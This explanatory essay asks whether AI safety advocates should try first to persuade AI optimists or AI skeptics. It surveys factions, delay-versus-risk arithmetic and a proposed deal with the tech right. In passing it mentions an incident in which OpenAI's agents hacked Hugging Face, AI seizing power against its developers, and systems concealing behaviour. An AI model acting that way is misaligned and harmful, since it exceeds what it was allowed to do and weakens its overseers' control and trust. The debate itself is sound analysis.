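# Whether AI safety advocates should put persuading AI optimists or AI skeptics first

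## Who the AI optimists and the AI skeptics are, and what it means to put one first

AI safety advocates work to reduce catastrophic or existential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, through policy, public argument or influence on the companies that build it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The advocates have limited time, money and credibility, and they disagree about whether to use them first to persuade AI optimists or AI skeptics. Optimists expect advanced AI to bring large benefits and think the risks are small or manageable. Skeptics doubt that AI is, or will soon be, as capable as its makers claim. The choice matters most in practice in the United States, where optimists have influence in the White House and a growing part of the public has turned against the industry.

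### A debate with three sides

Press coverage often sets "doomers" against optimists, which leaves out the skeptics. In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, Adam David Long (2023) proposed three clusters instead. Doomers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI will end the world. Boosters, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, fear that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving the world. Realists, such as the researchers Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worry about what powerful people will do with AI, and many of them think claims about the technology are vastly inflated.

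Long argued that on almost any important issue, two of these clusters agree against the third, and which two depends on the issue. Doomers and boosters think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, could arrive within a few years, but realists do not. Doomers and realists fear under-regulation more than over-regulation, unlike boosters. Realists and boosters think that focusing on existential risk now is a poor use of attention.

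Long's main example was the 2023 Munk Debate, in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued against Mitchell and the computer scientist Yann LeCun that AI research poses an existential threat. Long thought both opponents argued well but that their arguments did not fit together. LeCun treated the risks as engineering problems on the way to large benefits, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become threatening in the near term. A safety advocate has to answer LeCun about danger and Mitchell about capability, so a single speech written for both will leave one of them unanswered.

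The three-way division has lasted. Schneier also described three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center organized a November 2025 panel, *AI Triad*, around accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the question of whether AI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. They group safety advocates with most declared optimists as "transformationalists" because both expect the transformation to happen. They trace the disagreement with skeptics to three issues: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what span of time a forecast should cover, and what path technological progress follows over the long run. These are disagreements about history and philosophy more than about engineering. If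 that is right, an impressive new model may persuade a skeptic less than its builders expect.

### Where people and groups stand

Readers of Long's post objected that real people do not fall into such neat groups. One noted that the heads of the leading laboratories speak publicly about existential risk and build the technology anyway. Another suggested a two-by-two grid, with the speed of progress on one axis and the riskiness of AI on the other. This section uses a version of that grid whose axes are expected capability (how powerful a person thinks AI will become) and expected danger (how much harm they think it will do).

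Accelerationists are optimists who rate AI's capability high and its danger low. They want AI development sped up and oppose most rules that would slow it. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, and it treated AI safety as one of its chief adversaries. Its founders have said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, so they do not put the danger at zero. Fewer people use the label now. Justen argues in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the movement's spirit passed into the tech right, the investors, founders and officials on the American right who favor fast development and light regulation. Katie McQue's September 2026 guide to the factions for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, names Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, the former White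 House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman.

Safety advocates share the optimists' high estimate of AI's capabilities, but they also rate its danger as high. They include Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable systems, also belongs in this group, with complications. *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a New York Times article from September 2026, sorted executives into groups, with Amodei under "slow down" and OpenAI's Sam Altman under "shifted". The AI laboratories contain both optimists and safety advocates, and at least one chief executive has switched between the two groups more than once.

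Skeptics doubt that AI will become very capable, but they differ a good deal in how much danger they see. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to matter as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they argue that drastic measures against it would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), also rejects superintelligence, saying nobody knows how to build it. But he calls for intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic because he thinks pursuing it makes them reckless. As evidence, he cites the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

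American political writing also uses "skeptic" in another sense. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* applies it to religious and populist conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley, who see more dangers than opportunities in rapid AI development. The same article says that few people now doubt the technology's sophistication. The better term for these conservatives is "AI populist", which covers people on the left or right who oppose the AI industry mainly over jobs, data centers and concentrated power. Some populists expect AI to have very large effects. In Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon predicts the most radical transformation in human history.

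*AI Factions*, a guide by Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute (September 2026), lists six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage uses "AI Populists" for the progressive wing only. She writes that other factions answer the question of what AI is, whereas the AI Populists answer that of who has power. The AI Populists therefore have no fixed position on how capable AI is or will become, and an advocate who tries to convince them that superintelligence is near may be arguing about something they do not much care about.

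| Person or group | Expected capability | Expected danger | Wants AI companies restrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Hinton, Kokotajlo | Very high | Very high: extinction | Yes |
| Amodei | Very high | High: catastrophe, including bioweapons | Yes, while building |
| e/acc | Very high | Low | No |
| Sacks | High, without a sudden take-off | Low | No |
| Bannon | Very high | High: jobs, corporate power | Yes |
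| Gebru and the AI ethics camp | Low to moderate | High: bias, surveillance, labor | Yes |
| Newport | Moderate | Moderate: "cyber mayhem" | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | High, but slow and controllable | Moderate: as with past technologies | Not drastically |

These placements are approximate, and the danger column mixes different fears. One of Long's readers thought Bengio worried about both extinction and concentrated power, and Yudkowsky much more about extinction. The table also leaves out most of the population. Another reader remarked that people who expect little good or harm from AI have little reason to join a debate about it. Published maps of the factions therefore undercount them.

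Skeptics in the strict sense are less organized than populists. Justen, who works for a journalism center backed by a major AI safety funder, does not count the "normal technology" view as a tribe because nobody lobbies or holds conferences for it. An advocate who hopes to win over "the skeptics" as a political force will therefore mostly be dealing with populists.

### Are the optimists skeptics too?

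In *What the AI debate is really about*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024) concluded that most AI optimists are really superintelligence skeptics. He granted that a handful of true accelerationists exist, but thought that the vast majority of people opposed to the doomers doubt that AI will far exceed human ability, whether or not they like today's AI. Hard skeptics among them expect a bubble to burst, while soft skeptics also see a Silicon Valley hype cycle but like hype cycles. Yglesias called the whole camp "normalizers" because they hold the same opinions about AI that they held about crypto or social media.

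A year later Sacks, then in the White House, argued in a post reprinted by Marginal Revolution as *David Sacks is correct* (2025) that the doomer narratives were wrong because they had predicted a rapid take-off to a godlike superintelligence. He saw several rival models that performed similarly and were becoming more specialized. His argument was about capability, and he did not claim that people could control a superintelligence if one appeared. *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) quotes his caveat that the situation could change. For someone who reasons this way, the pace of AI progress is a crux, a question whose answer would change his view of the larger dispute.

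In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) generalizes the point from the safety side, arguing that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. But he also says that a large share of laboratory staff, and the laboratories themselves, expect superintelligence. Brockman, who runs one of those laboratories and helps fund the tech right's campaigns, therefore fits Yglesias's description poorly. The founder of e/acc, who looks forward to intelligence leaving biology behind, is also a poor fit. Yglesias's "vast majority" is an impression from months of reading and conversation, and it seems truer of investors and officials than of the people building the systems.

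To the extent that he is right, a soft skeptic in the White House needs to hear the argument about capability first, just as a hard skeptic in a university does. That removes the most obvious reason for choosing one audience over the other, since advocates who favor the optimists often assume that optimists already accept that AI will be powerful and need only the argument about danger. The two skeptics would still differ in how they feel about the industry and in what they can do about it.

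### Persuading, allying, mobilizing and defeating

Arguments over whom to put first tend to run together four activities that need different things from an audience.

Changing a group's beliefs is the most demanding goal. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, to arrive as fast as possible, according to a statement from around 1998 that Justen quotes. He became its best-known opponent after years of failing to find a safe design.

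Allying with a group on a measure requires no such conversion. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Gage credits its defeat to a coalition that ranged from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders to Bannon and Hawley. Bannon and Sanders shared a platform again in September 2026, NPR reports, though Sanders wanted an immediate pause on AI development and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and China cut off from American AI. Such alliances can also be uncomfortable. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with many of AI's opponents about slowing it down but expresses discomfort with joining a style of objection that has done real harm in housing and nuclear power.

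Mobilizing means getting people to act on a view they already hold. It usually aims to raise an issue's salience, which is how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Gage describes the campaign to halt data centers as the AI Populists' main source of popular power. A resident who turns up to oppose a data center may have no opinion about superintelligence, and the organizer does not need her to form one.

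Defeating a group means removing its power to act, whatever it believes. Gage's November edition, *The AI factions* (2026), quotes the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), as wanting to make AI money "politically toxic". Advocates can try to persuade the tech right or to defeat it, but doing both at once is hard because they would be courting the same donors they vilify.

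Putting an audience first here means devoting the larger share of scarce effort to changing that audience's beliefs. An advocate who puts the optimists first can still ally with populists on a bill.

### A way to compare audiences

The following formula is this reference's own device, meant only to keep the considerations apart:

Value of effort = (leverage × chance of changing minds × change in behavior) + spillover

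Leverage is how much governments or AI companies would do differently if the audience changed its mind and acted fully on the change. The chance of changing minds is the probability that a given amount of effort succeeds. The change in behavior runs from 0, for an audience that agrees but carries on as before, to 1, for one that acts fully on its new belief. Spillover is the effect, which may be negative, on everyone else's views and behavior. A fair comparison requires the same amount of effort for both audiences.

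Behavior needs its own term because people's conduct does not always match their beliefs about AI risk. Mowshowitz noted in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast repeatedly agreed that existential risk from AI is real, in the same episode in which they attacked the people who worry about it. Newport, by contrast, wants the laboratories restrained but does not believe in the danger that most alarms safety advocates. Persuading him to believe in superintelligence might change his conduct very little.

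Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimists are a small group of investors and officials with a leverage of 100. A year's work has a 5 percent chance of persuading them, and if persuaded they would make 60 percent of the change in behavior that advocates want. The skeptics have a leverage of only 20, but a year's work has a 20 percent chance of persuading them, and they would then make 50 percent of the change.

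| Audience | Leverage | Chance | Behavior | Direct value | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skeptics | 20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the direct value of persuading optimists is 3.0 and that of persuading skeptics is 2.0, so optimists rank first. Suppose also that courting optimists loses the advocates the trust of populists who had been voting their way, which subtracts 1.5, while newly convinced skeptics make a few undecided legislators listen, which adds 0.5. Skeptics then rank first, with 2.5 to the optimists' 1.5. With these direct values, the order reverses whenever the indirect effect of choosing skeptics exceeds that of choosing optimists by more than 1.0.

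Spillover could just as easily favor putting optimists first. If outreach to skeptics led Republican officials to treat AI safety as a cause of the left, and this lowered the value of that outreach by 1.0, while outreach to optimists had no side effects, then outreach to optimists would be worth 3.0 and outreach to skeptics 1.0.

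## The case for persuading the optimists

Advocates who would put the optimists first argue that persuading them would affect events more directly than persuading people with no hand in the work, because optimists build AI, fund it and advise the governments that could regulate it. On this view, optimists already expect AI to transform the world, so advocates would only have to convince them of the danger. They are also few enough to reach through private conversation instead of mass campaigns. Optimists who came to see the danger would have their own reasons to act on it, since they too would die if advanced AI killed everyone.

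In terms of the formula above, these advocates claim that persuading optimists offers high leverage, a decent chance of changing minds and a large change in behavior. Optimists may hold a good deal of power, but the rest of the argument needs some qualification.

### How few people would be enough

In 2022 some safety researchers complained that their field had put nearly all its effort into technical problems and very little into persuading the AI industry. In the boldest version of their view, humanity would survive if and only if the industry took the risk seriously. They guessed that AI researchers spent 49 hours on other work for every hour on safety, but warned that the figure might be badly off. At that ratio, safety research would double if every researcher moved 2 percent of their working time to it.

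Safety advocates also had a reason to start persuading optimists before anyone knew how to make AI safe. If someone found a reliable safety method that raised the computing power needed to train a model by 10 percent, researchers who did not take the danger seriously would probably leave it out.

Other safety researchers doubted that this would be enough. They expected computing power to keep getting cheaper and techniques to keep spreading, so that someone outside the industry would eventually build an unsafe system unless the technical problem had been solved by then. On this view, persuading the industry gives researchers more time to solve it. Critics also pointed out that AI researchers and managers knew the subject, had already heard the risk argument and had not accepted it. One suggested asking them to agree only that long-term risks deserved more work, and warned that most of those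 who agreed would still not change careers. Graduate students, for example, needed publishable results within a year or two, and safety topics seldom offered them. These objections concern the behavior term of the formula, since an advocate may persuade a whole profession without changing how it works.

By 2025, advocates had a much smaller audience to persuade in Washington. In *The Devil You Know*, an essay on relations between safety advocates and the tech right, Anton Leicht (2025) wrote that a few officials at the White House and the Commerce Department largely controlled technology policy. They had resisted stricter controls on exports to China and written the AI Action Plan, the administration's program for the technology. Persuading a handful of them could have changed federal policy. But an official's private change of mind does not bind his successor, so advocates who rely on a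 few people may have to start again with each new appointment. Leicht remarked that Sacks had lasted far longer than observers predicted, and Sacks has since left his White House post.

### What optimists say about the danger

If Yglesias is right that most optimists are superintelligence skeptics, the claim that they already accept half of the argument is only partly true. Leicht credits the tech right with a basic understanding of the technology, but he says informed observers disagree with them on points including the prospect of fast progress toward advanced capabilities.

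The argument that AI is dangerous has had a mixed reception even among people who expect superintelligence. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) sets out Yudkowsky's position that nobody knows how to make AI safe or has a plausible program for finding out, and that there will be no second chance because the first AGI to escape control and improve itself will end humanity. The writer found that few people had tried to refute this. Accelerationists either dismissed a caricature of it or wanted to go ahead despite the risk. Advocates can still present the real argument to those who dismissed a caricature, but those who want to go ahead anyway have already heard it and need a different argument about what the risk is worth taking for.

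A more serious reply is that people make technologies safe by building and using them. The New Atlantis attributes this view to e/acc, whose adherents want to press on because they think people learn only by doing. To answer it, an advocate has to explain why trial and error would fail with AI, not just repeat that the danger is large. Yudkowsky offers such an explanation when he claims that there would be no second chances.

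The name e/acc parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Effective altruists have disagreed about whether to answer e/acc at all. Some were against it because they thought e/acc's arguments were weak and its influence small, while others pointed to its converts among executives. One effective altruist who thought the arguments poor still tried to reconstruct what a sincere person might see in them. In this reconstruction, a respectable argument about an empirical question either produces direct evidence or starts from the broad class to which the subject belongs and departs from it only in small, careful steps. Someone who sees no direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, and who puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies, may fairly think that the doomers have done neither. The reply was that policy for large future changes requires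 some speculation, because waiting for proof means accepting whatever comes.

The people who wanted to answer e/acc had the stronger argument in this dispute, at least on the assumptions of the optimists-first case. That case depends on reaching a few influential people, so who belongs to a movement matters more than its size. Mother Jones linked e/acc to Andreessen, and an advocate who meets an investor or official from the tech right will still have to answer e/acc's arguments, even if nobody uses that name.

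### The interest everyone has in survival

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, gives the clearest statement of the appeal to shared interest. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) asks what accelerationists would have won if they gained control over the pace of AI. She had published the essay on her blog in November 2024 with the subtitle "The doomed dog's victory", which refers to a dog that has escaped from its owner and run into the road. The dog has won the contest with its owner, but whether it is better off depends on the traffic.

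Grace thinks most power struggles are over who gets more at the other's expense. With AI risk, most people are on the same side because "we all benefit from not being dead", and everyone would benefit from a great future. They disagree about how dangerous it is to get there, which is a question of fact. Accelerationists who won and were wrong about the danger would suffer as much as anyone, and advocates who stopped AI for no good reason would lose a great future too. An advocate who accepts this can approach an optimist without asking him to give up anything he wants.

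Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the objection that someone else will build the technology first if others slow down. She argues that the AI contest is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. She compares it to champions playing chess in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies and governments may likewise be racing even though winning would get them nothing they want.

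One reader of the original essay found a gap in Grace's argument. Some accelerationists might use powerful AI to take control of everyone else, and the winner's interests would then differ from the losers'. The argument holds for human extinction and for AI that escapes all human control, but it is much less persuasive to a laboratory head or a government that expects to keep control and use it.

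Other readers questioned whether accelerationists share even an interest in avoiding extinction. Adam Kaufman, replying to Grace on the forum LessWrong, said that some people would gladly accept a 50 percent chance of death for a 50 percent chance of a superintelligence that served human aims. Others would refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction for a 90 percent chance of utopia, and both groups could understand the facts perfectly. A commenter called lumpenspace went further, holding that more intelligence is good until there is nothing else in the universe, whether or not humans are part of it. On that view, human extinction need not be a loss.

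Logan Riggs, another participant, thought Kaufman had described the wrong choice. A terminally ill patient might reasonably take an even chance of death or utopia, because he would otherwise die within the year, but most people can wait for better odds. David Patterson objected that the gambler also risks other people's lives. He imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10 percent chance of killing her and a 50 percent chance of extending her life to 200. The injection would greatly increase her life expectancy, but her mother would still be very upset. A third commenter compared this to early smallpox inoculation, which also deliberately endangered people to protect them, so Patterson's example does not settle the matter for every set of odds. It does show that being willing to risk his own life does not give an optimist the right to risk everyone else's.

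An advocate has more reason to care how common such gamblers are than whether any exist. Knight Lee, replying to Kaufman, thought that support for acceleration correlated strongly with a low estimate of the danger. He conceded that some accelerationists see a real risk and race anyway, but thought they mostly did so because they feared what a rival country would do with superintelligence. What a rival would do is also partly a question of fact. This is one commenter's impression, but if it is right, Grace's argument applies to most of the people an advocate would want to persuade.

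Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, gave a more moderate version of the objection from values. He argued that slowing AI might delay medical technologies that would have saved people's aging parents and billions of others. He thinks delay kills people, and that we can estimate roughly how many. He does not want to gamble with humanity for the thrill of it. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much the loss from delay should count.

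### The arithmetic of delay

In the thread under Grace's essay, Riggs argued that delaying AI by a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 percentage point. About 1 percent of people die each year, and if safe advanced AI would end death from aging and disease, those lives would be lost with each year of delay. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, used 0.7 percent instead. United Nations estimates put deaths at roughly 62 million a year in a population of about 8.2 billion, or 0.76 percent, which Riggs rounded up.

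A slightly more exact version, which is this reference's own, starts with three quantities. Let *d* be the share of people who die each year, *p* the probability of extinction if nobody delays, and *r* the amount by which a year's delay reduces that probability. Without delay, the expected share of living people who reach the good outcome is 1 − *p*. With delay, it is (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *r*). Delay is better when

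*r* > (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If *p* is 10 percent, about Riggs's own estimate, the delay has to remove 0.69 percentage points of risk. If *p* is 50 percent, it has to remove only 0.38 points, because half of the people who die while waiting would have died from AI anyway. Someone who puts the total risk below about 0.75 percent cannot justify a year's delay on these terms, because it would have to remove more risk than exists.

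Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent. On that estimate, a year's pause would have to eliminate nearly a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. He doubted that it would, because safety research depends on building and using AI systems, and a pause would interrupt both. This is a more careful version of the argument about learning by doing.

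Greenblatt answered with a more specific proposal to halt progress for two years at around the point when AI systems could do all the work relevant to safety. Advances in underlying capability would stop or slow, but companies would keep applying existing systems. He thought this would cut the risk of AI seizing power against its developers' intentions by around a half, or maybe a third. The table applies the same arithmetic to a two-year pause, counting only people now alive.

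| Risk without a pause | Reduction needed | Reduction if the pause removes a half | Reduction if it removes a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 5.0 points | 3.3 points |

By Barnett's own estimate of the risk, Greenblatt's pause is worth having if it removes half of the danger, but not quite if it removes a third. The comparison is rough, because an AI could seize power without killing everyone, but both rows cover the same people and use the same method of valuing their lives. At this point, the two men disagree about how much useful safety work researchers could do in two years, and evidence could help settle that. An advocate talking to someone like Barnett should focus on that question.

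Values matter more once future people count. Michael Dickens pointed out that Riggs's rule holds only for someone who does not care at all about people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a year's delay would not. The next table keeps the risk at 10 percent and adds illustrative numbers of future people.

| People who count | Reduction that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
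| The living only | 0.69 points |
| The living and 100 billion future people | 0.05 points |
| The living and 1 trillion future people | 0.006 points |

The threshold falls by a factor of more than a hundred, so even a delay that improves safety very little becomes worthwhile. Greenblatt's own threshold was lower still, at 0.002 percent, if the deaths during the delay were its only harm. He raised it to 0.1 percent to allow for other dangers of waiting, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that left worse governments in charge of AI.

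Barnett rejected the step from counting living people to counting future ones. He argued that future people are only potential, since present choices decide whether they will exist, and that anyone who counts them should also count future AIs, whose preferences he thinks would very likely matter morally. On that view, if AIs replaced humanity, they would be the future generations. Human extinction would then not destroy most of the future's value, so the trillion in the last row hardly affects the calculation. Forecasts of AI progress will not resolve this disagreement, and an advocate who opens with the interests of distant generations gives such an optimist a reason to stop listening.

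The participants also disagreed about what ordinary people would accept. Greenblatt thought the common-sense threshold was nearer 0.1 percent than 1 percent, since people care more about their children's lives and humanity's future than about defeating aging. Barnett thought it was closer to 1 percent, citing how much more societies spend on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that societies spend even less on preventing death from old age, so the same evidence would suggest that people don't much mind dying of old age either. Riggs conceded that a parent who cared mostly about young children, who are unlikely to die in any given year, would happily accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points.

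Someone who counts only the living should, oddly, be willing to flip a switch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of making them immortal, if there were no other route to immortality. When Yair Halberstadt asked whether someone who reasoned this way would do it, Riggs's first reaction was "nope!". An optimist who would also refuse must value something besides the number of people who escape death, such as the ordinary years that everyone would otherwise have had or the continuation of humanity. He should then accept a delay in exchange for a smaller reduction in risk.

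### Money

A skeptical reader may think all of this is beside the point because many optimists have a financial interest in optimism. Mother Jones described e/acc's followers as wanting every dollar of tech money to go back into tech companies, and noted that Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of them. People with that much at stake may find reasons to doubt any argument for slowing down. One of Grace's readers argued that status is also a motive, since people have often risked death for standing among their peers, and the creators of AGI will gain prestige until something goes wrong.

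The usual reply is that investors would lose everything if AI caused human extinction. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* gives a reason for caution that does not depend on extinction. It argues that rushing ahead without safeguards "virtually guarantees" a serious accident, which would turn the public against AI as Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. The resulting slowdown could last for decades, so an accelerationist who wants AI soon should accept moderate caution now. The essay's reasoning does not support "virtually guarantees", but even a substantial chance of losing the whole industry for a generation should worry anyone with long-term holdings in it.

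Both replies show that optimists would lose from a catastrophe, but not that any one of them gains by acting alone. A company that slows down gives up revenue at once, and its rivals carry on, so the total risk hardly falls. Its chief executive could accept Grace's argument in full and still keep building. He would have much better reason to support a rule that also bound his rivals, so an advocate who persuades him should steer him toward supporting one. Without such a rule, conviction can lead someone to build AI himself. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the writings of the "doomers" inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

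### A bargain with the tech right

Leicht supports a deal that could secure such a rule without the two sides first agreeing about extinction. Under the deal, proposed by policy analyst Dean Ball, safety advocates would accept federal preemption of state AI laws, and the tech right would accept federal safety regulation of the most advanced systems.

The plan has to explain why the tech right attacks safety advocates so often. Leicht notes that safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents, and that populists who want to protect jobs should offend it more. He accepts that old feuds in Silicon Valley and mistakes by the safety movement may play a part, but he stresses party politics. There are no AI safety senators and no effective altruists among Republican politicians, so attacking safety advocates has no political consequences for the tech right. If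 Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same tone, powerful Republicans would have started asking what the tech right was doing so close to the president. If this is correct, better arguments about risk will not stop the attacks, because ignorance of the arguments did not cause them, but a change in political incentives might.

Leicht thinks those incentives are changing. The tech right brings the Republican coalition money, expertise and business ties but few voters, so it has done best on subjects that few voters care about. As AI begins to affect jobs, children and electricity prices, the tech right has to fight other Republicans more often, and by the 2028 election its leading figures could become a burden to the party's candidate. Many people see its $100 million super PAC, Leading the Future, as modeled on Fairshake, which frightened politicians into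 supporting the cryptocurrency industry. Leicht doubts that the same approach will work for AI. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians gave up little by going along, but attacks from the AI industry may win a candidate votes.

He nevertheless advises safety advocates against trying to end the tech right's influence. The likely replacements are populists who know less about the technology. They might restrict exports that let other countries share in AI's benefits, protect jobs with rules that hurt workers later, and drive dangerous development into secrecy. A Republican Party united behind them would also leave outsiders less room to influence legislation than a divided one does. He doubts that removing the tech right would even bring back tighter controls on chip exports, because Nvidia, which makes the chips, has direct access to the president.

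This case is weakest on safety itself, and Leicht is candid about that. He says that anyone who thinks a general slowdown in deployment would help should prefer AI's opponents in charge. Many safety advocates do think a slowdown would help. For them, populists who would obstruct AI for the wrong reasons may still be better than technologists who understand it and want it to move faster. Leicht's other evidence is modest. He points to some useful safety measures in the AI Action Plan and hopes that people who understand the technology will react sensibly when something goes wrong.

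The deal would also require restraint from both sides. Safety advocates would have to hold back while an old adversary was in trouble, and the tech right would have to stop going after them. When Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, posted a list of the tech right's grievances, Leicht read it as a sign of openness and urged safety advocates to answer it seriously. His later essay, *Failing the Future*, suggests that the two sides had not moved much closer. In it, he complained of months of "regulatory nihilism" and told safety advocates that the accelerationists' losses did not mean that safety advocates were winning.

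Such a bargain is an alliance in the sense used above, because the tech right could agree to it while still thinking extinction is a fantasy. It is a stronger reason to talk to optimists than to spend most of the effort on changing their beliefs. It also depends on pressure from elsewhere. According to Leicht, the tech right has a reason to compromise because the public and the populists are turning against AI. An advocate who courted only the optimists would leave that pressure to other people.

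## The case for persuading the skeptics

AI skeptics doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity. Advocates who favor starting with them point out that skeptics have influence in universities, journalism, unions and the political left, and that many already want AI companies restrained. Skeptics base their doubts on claims about what AI can do, which new systems could disprove. Meanwhile, some tell the public that warnings of extinction are marketing, which gives legislators a reason to ignore the people who issue them.

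The case for persuading skeptics first is that people who already distrust the AI companies need only learn how powerful AI may become, which is the reverse of the case for persuading optimists first.

### Where skeptics have influence

Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for Transformer, traces the spread of the skeptical claim that a language model merely predicts the next word and has no grasp of what the words refer to. He found versions of it in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, and in a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. Its best-known source is a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which compared such models to "stochastic parrots" and has about 8,000 citations. These figures do not measure the number of skeptics, but people who learn about AI from left-wing magazines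 will often read that its limits are beyond dispute.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that universities also lean skeptical because researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to companies, partly for the computing power they need. Those who stay are more doubtful on average, so a reader who trusts academics and distrusts industry hears mostly from doubters. Kagan-Kans thinks the split has probably made industry too optimistic as well.

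He worries that the left will have nothing to offer if the skeptics are wrong. People who think AI is a bubble can wait for it to burst, so they have little reason to work on mass job loss or on treaties to slow a race to superintelligence. Safety advocates therefore lose potential partners who know a lot about regulating corporations.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also explained why extinction warnings sound like marketing. Chief executives keep building technology that they say might destroy the world, so newcomers conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. An advocate can point to people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. But it is unclear how much the suspicion of marketing hurts advocates, since one prominent skeptic concedes that talk of existential risk has persuaded lawmakers and journalists far better than skepticism has.

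### What a skeptic would add to the safety debate

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, an AI skeptic, compares attending a conference on AGI to sitting through a service of somebody else's religion. He describes the other attendees as well-meaning experts who rely on flimsy evidence, chiefly personal anecdotes and a faith in scaling laws, the observed patterns of models improving with more data and computing power. He thinks people often mistake more polished language for better reasoning, and that speakers confuse progress in language models with progress in AI generally.

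Salvaggio's larger complaint is about vocabulary. People in AI policy have settled on terms such as "safety" and "responsibility", which believers and skeptics can both use without arguing about AGI. He sees the practical appeal, since officials have little time for a lecture about words. But he says that people who thought AGI was inevitable shaped this vocabulary, and that it leaves room to discuss how AGI might control society but not how AI companies might. Participants who raise doubts first apologize and insist that they are not skeptics. His example of a missing subject is the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led manufacturers to change how they built cars. He says nobody at an AGI conference wants to discuss it because corporate power counts as politics.

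Salvaggio thinks safety advocates would benefit from listening to skeptics. They would rank harms by likelihood, and so give more weight to well-documented ones such as biased automated decisions. They would treat a product's social effects as part of its safety and examine them before release, instead of leaving users to find out whether it is safe. They would also pay more attention to the officials and managers who decide where to automate.

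The last gain concerns people trusting brittle systems with decisions the systems cannot handle, a danger he thinks talk of AGI makes worse. Listeners trust a system less when an engineer describes a bad output as a malfunction, but they may come away more impressed by its powers if she describes it as deception.

A safety advocate could accept most of this and still worry about extinction. The point about deception is harder to accept, because an engineer who treats deliberate concealment as an ordinary fault may look for the wrong remedy. Still, advocates can describe what a system did before arguing about whether it acted deliberately.

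Salvaggio's essay supports the skeptics-first strategy less than its title suggests. He wants skeptics to take part in the debate as skeptics, so if safety advocates converted him, they would lose most of what he says he has to offer.

### A case against doomers and accelerationists

*AI Doomer Doublethink*, an early 2026 essay by a self-described skeptic in the newsletter Internet of Bugs, takes a much harsher view. He wants society to deal first with harms AI is already causing, including fake intimate images, invented court cases and faulty facial recognition. He thinks the accelerationists are either true believers in an AI utopia or people who stand to profit. He suspects some doomers of being grifters too, and argues that their reasoning helps Silicon Valley whatever their motives.

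He reaches this conclusion by extending the doomers' argument. They hold that humans couldn't control a superintelligence, so governments must ban it. He says no ban would reach every country, and nobody could verify one, because training an AI leaves no telltale sign like the radiation from a nuclear test. Since only another superintelligence could resist a hostile one, he argues, the "good" side must build it first and accept every present harm as necessary to win.

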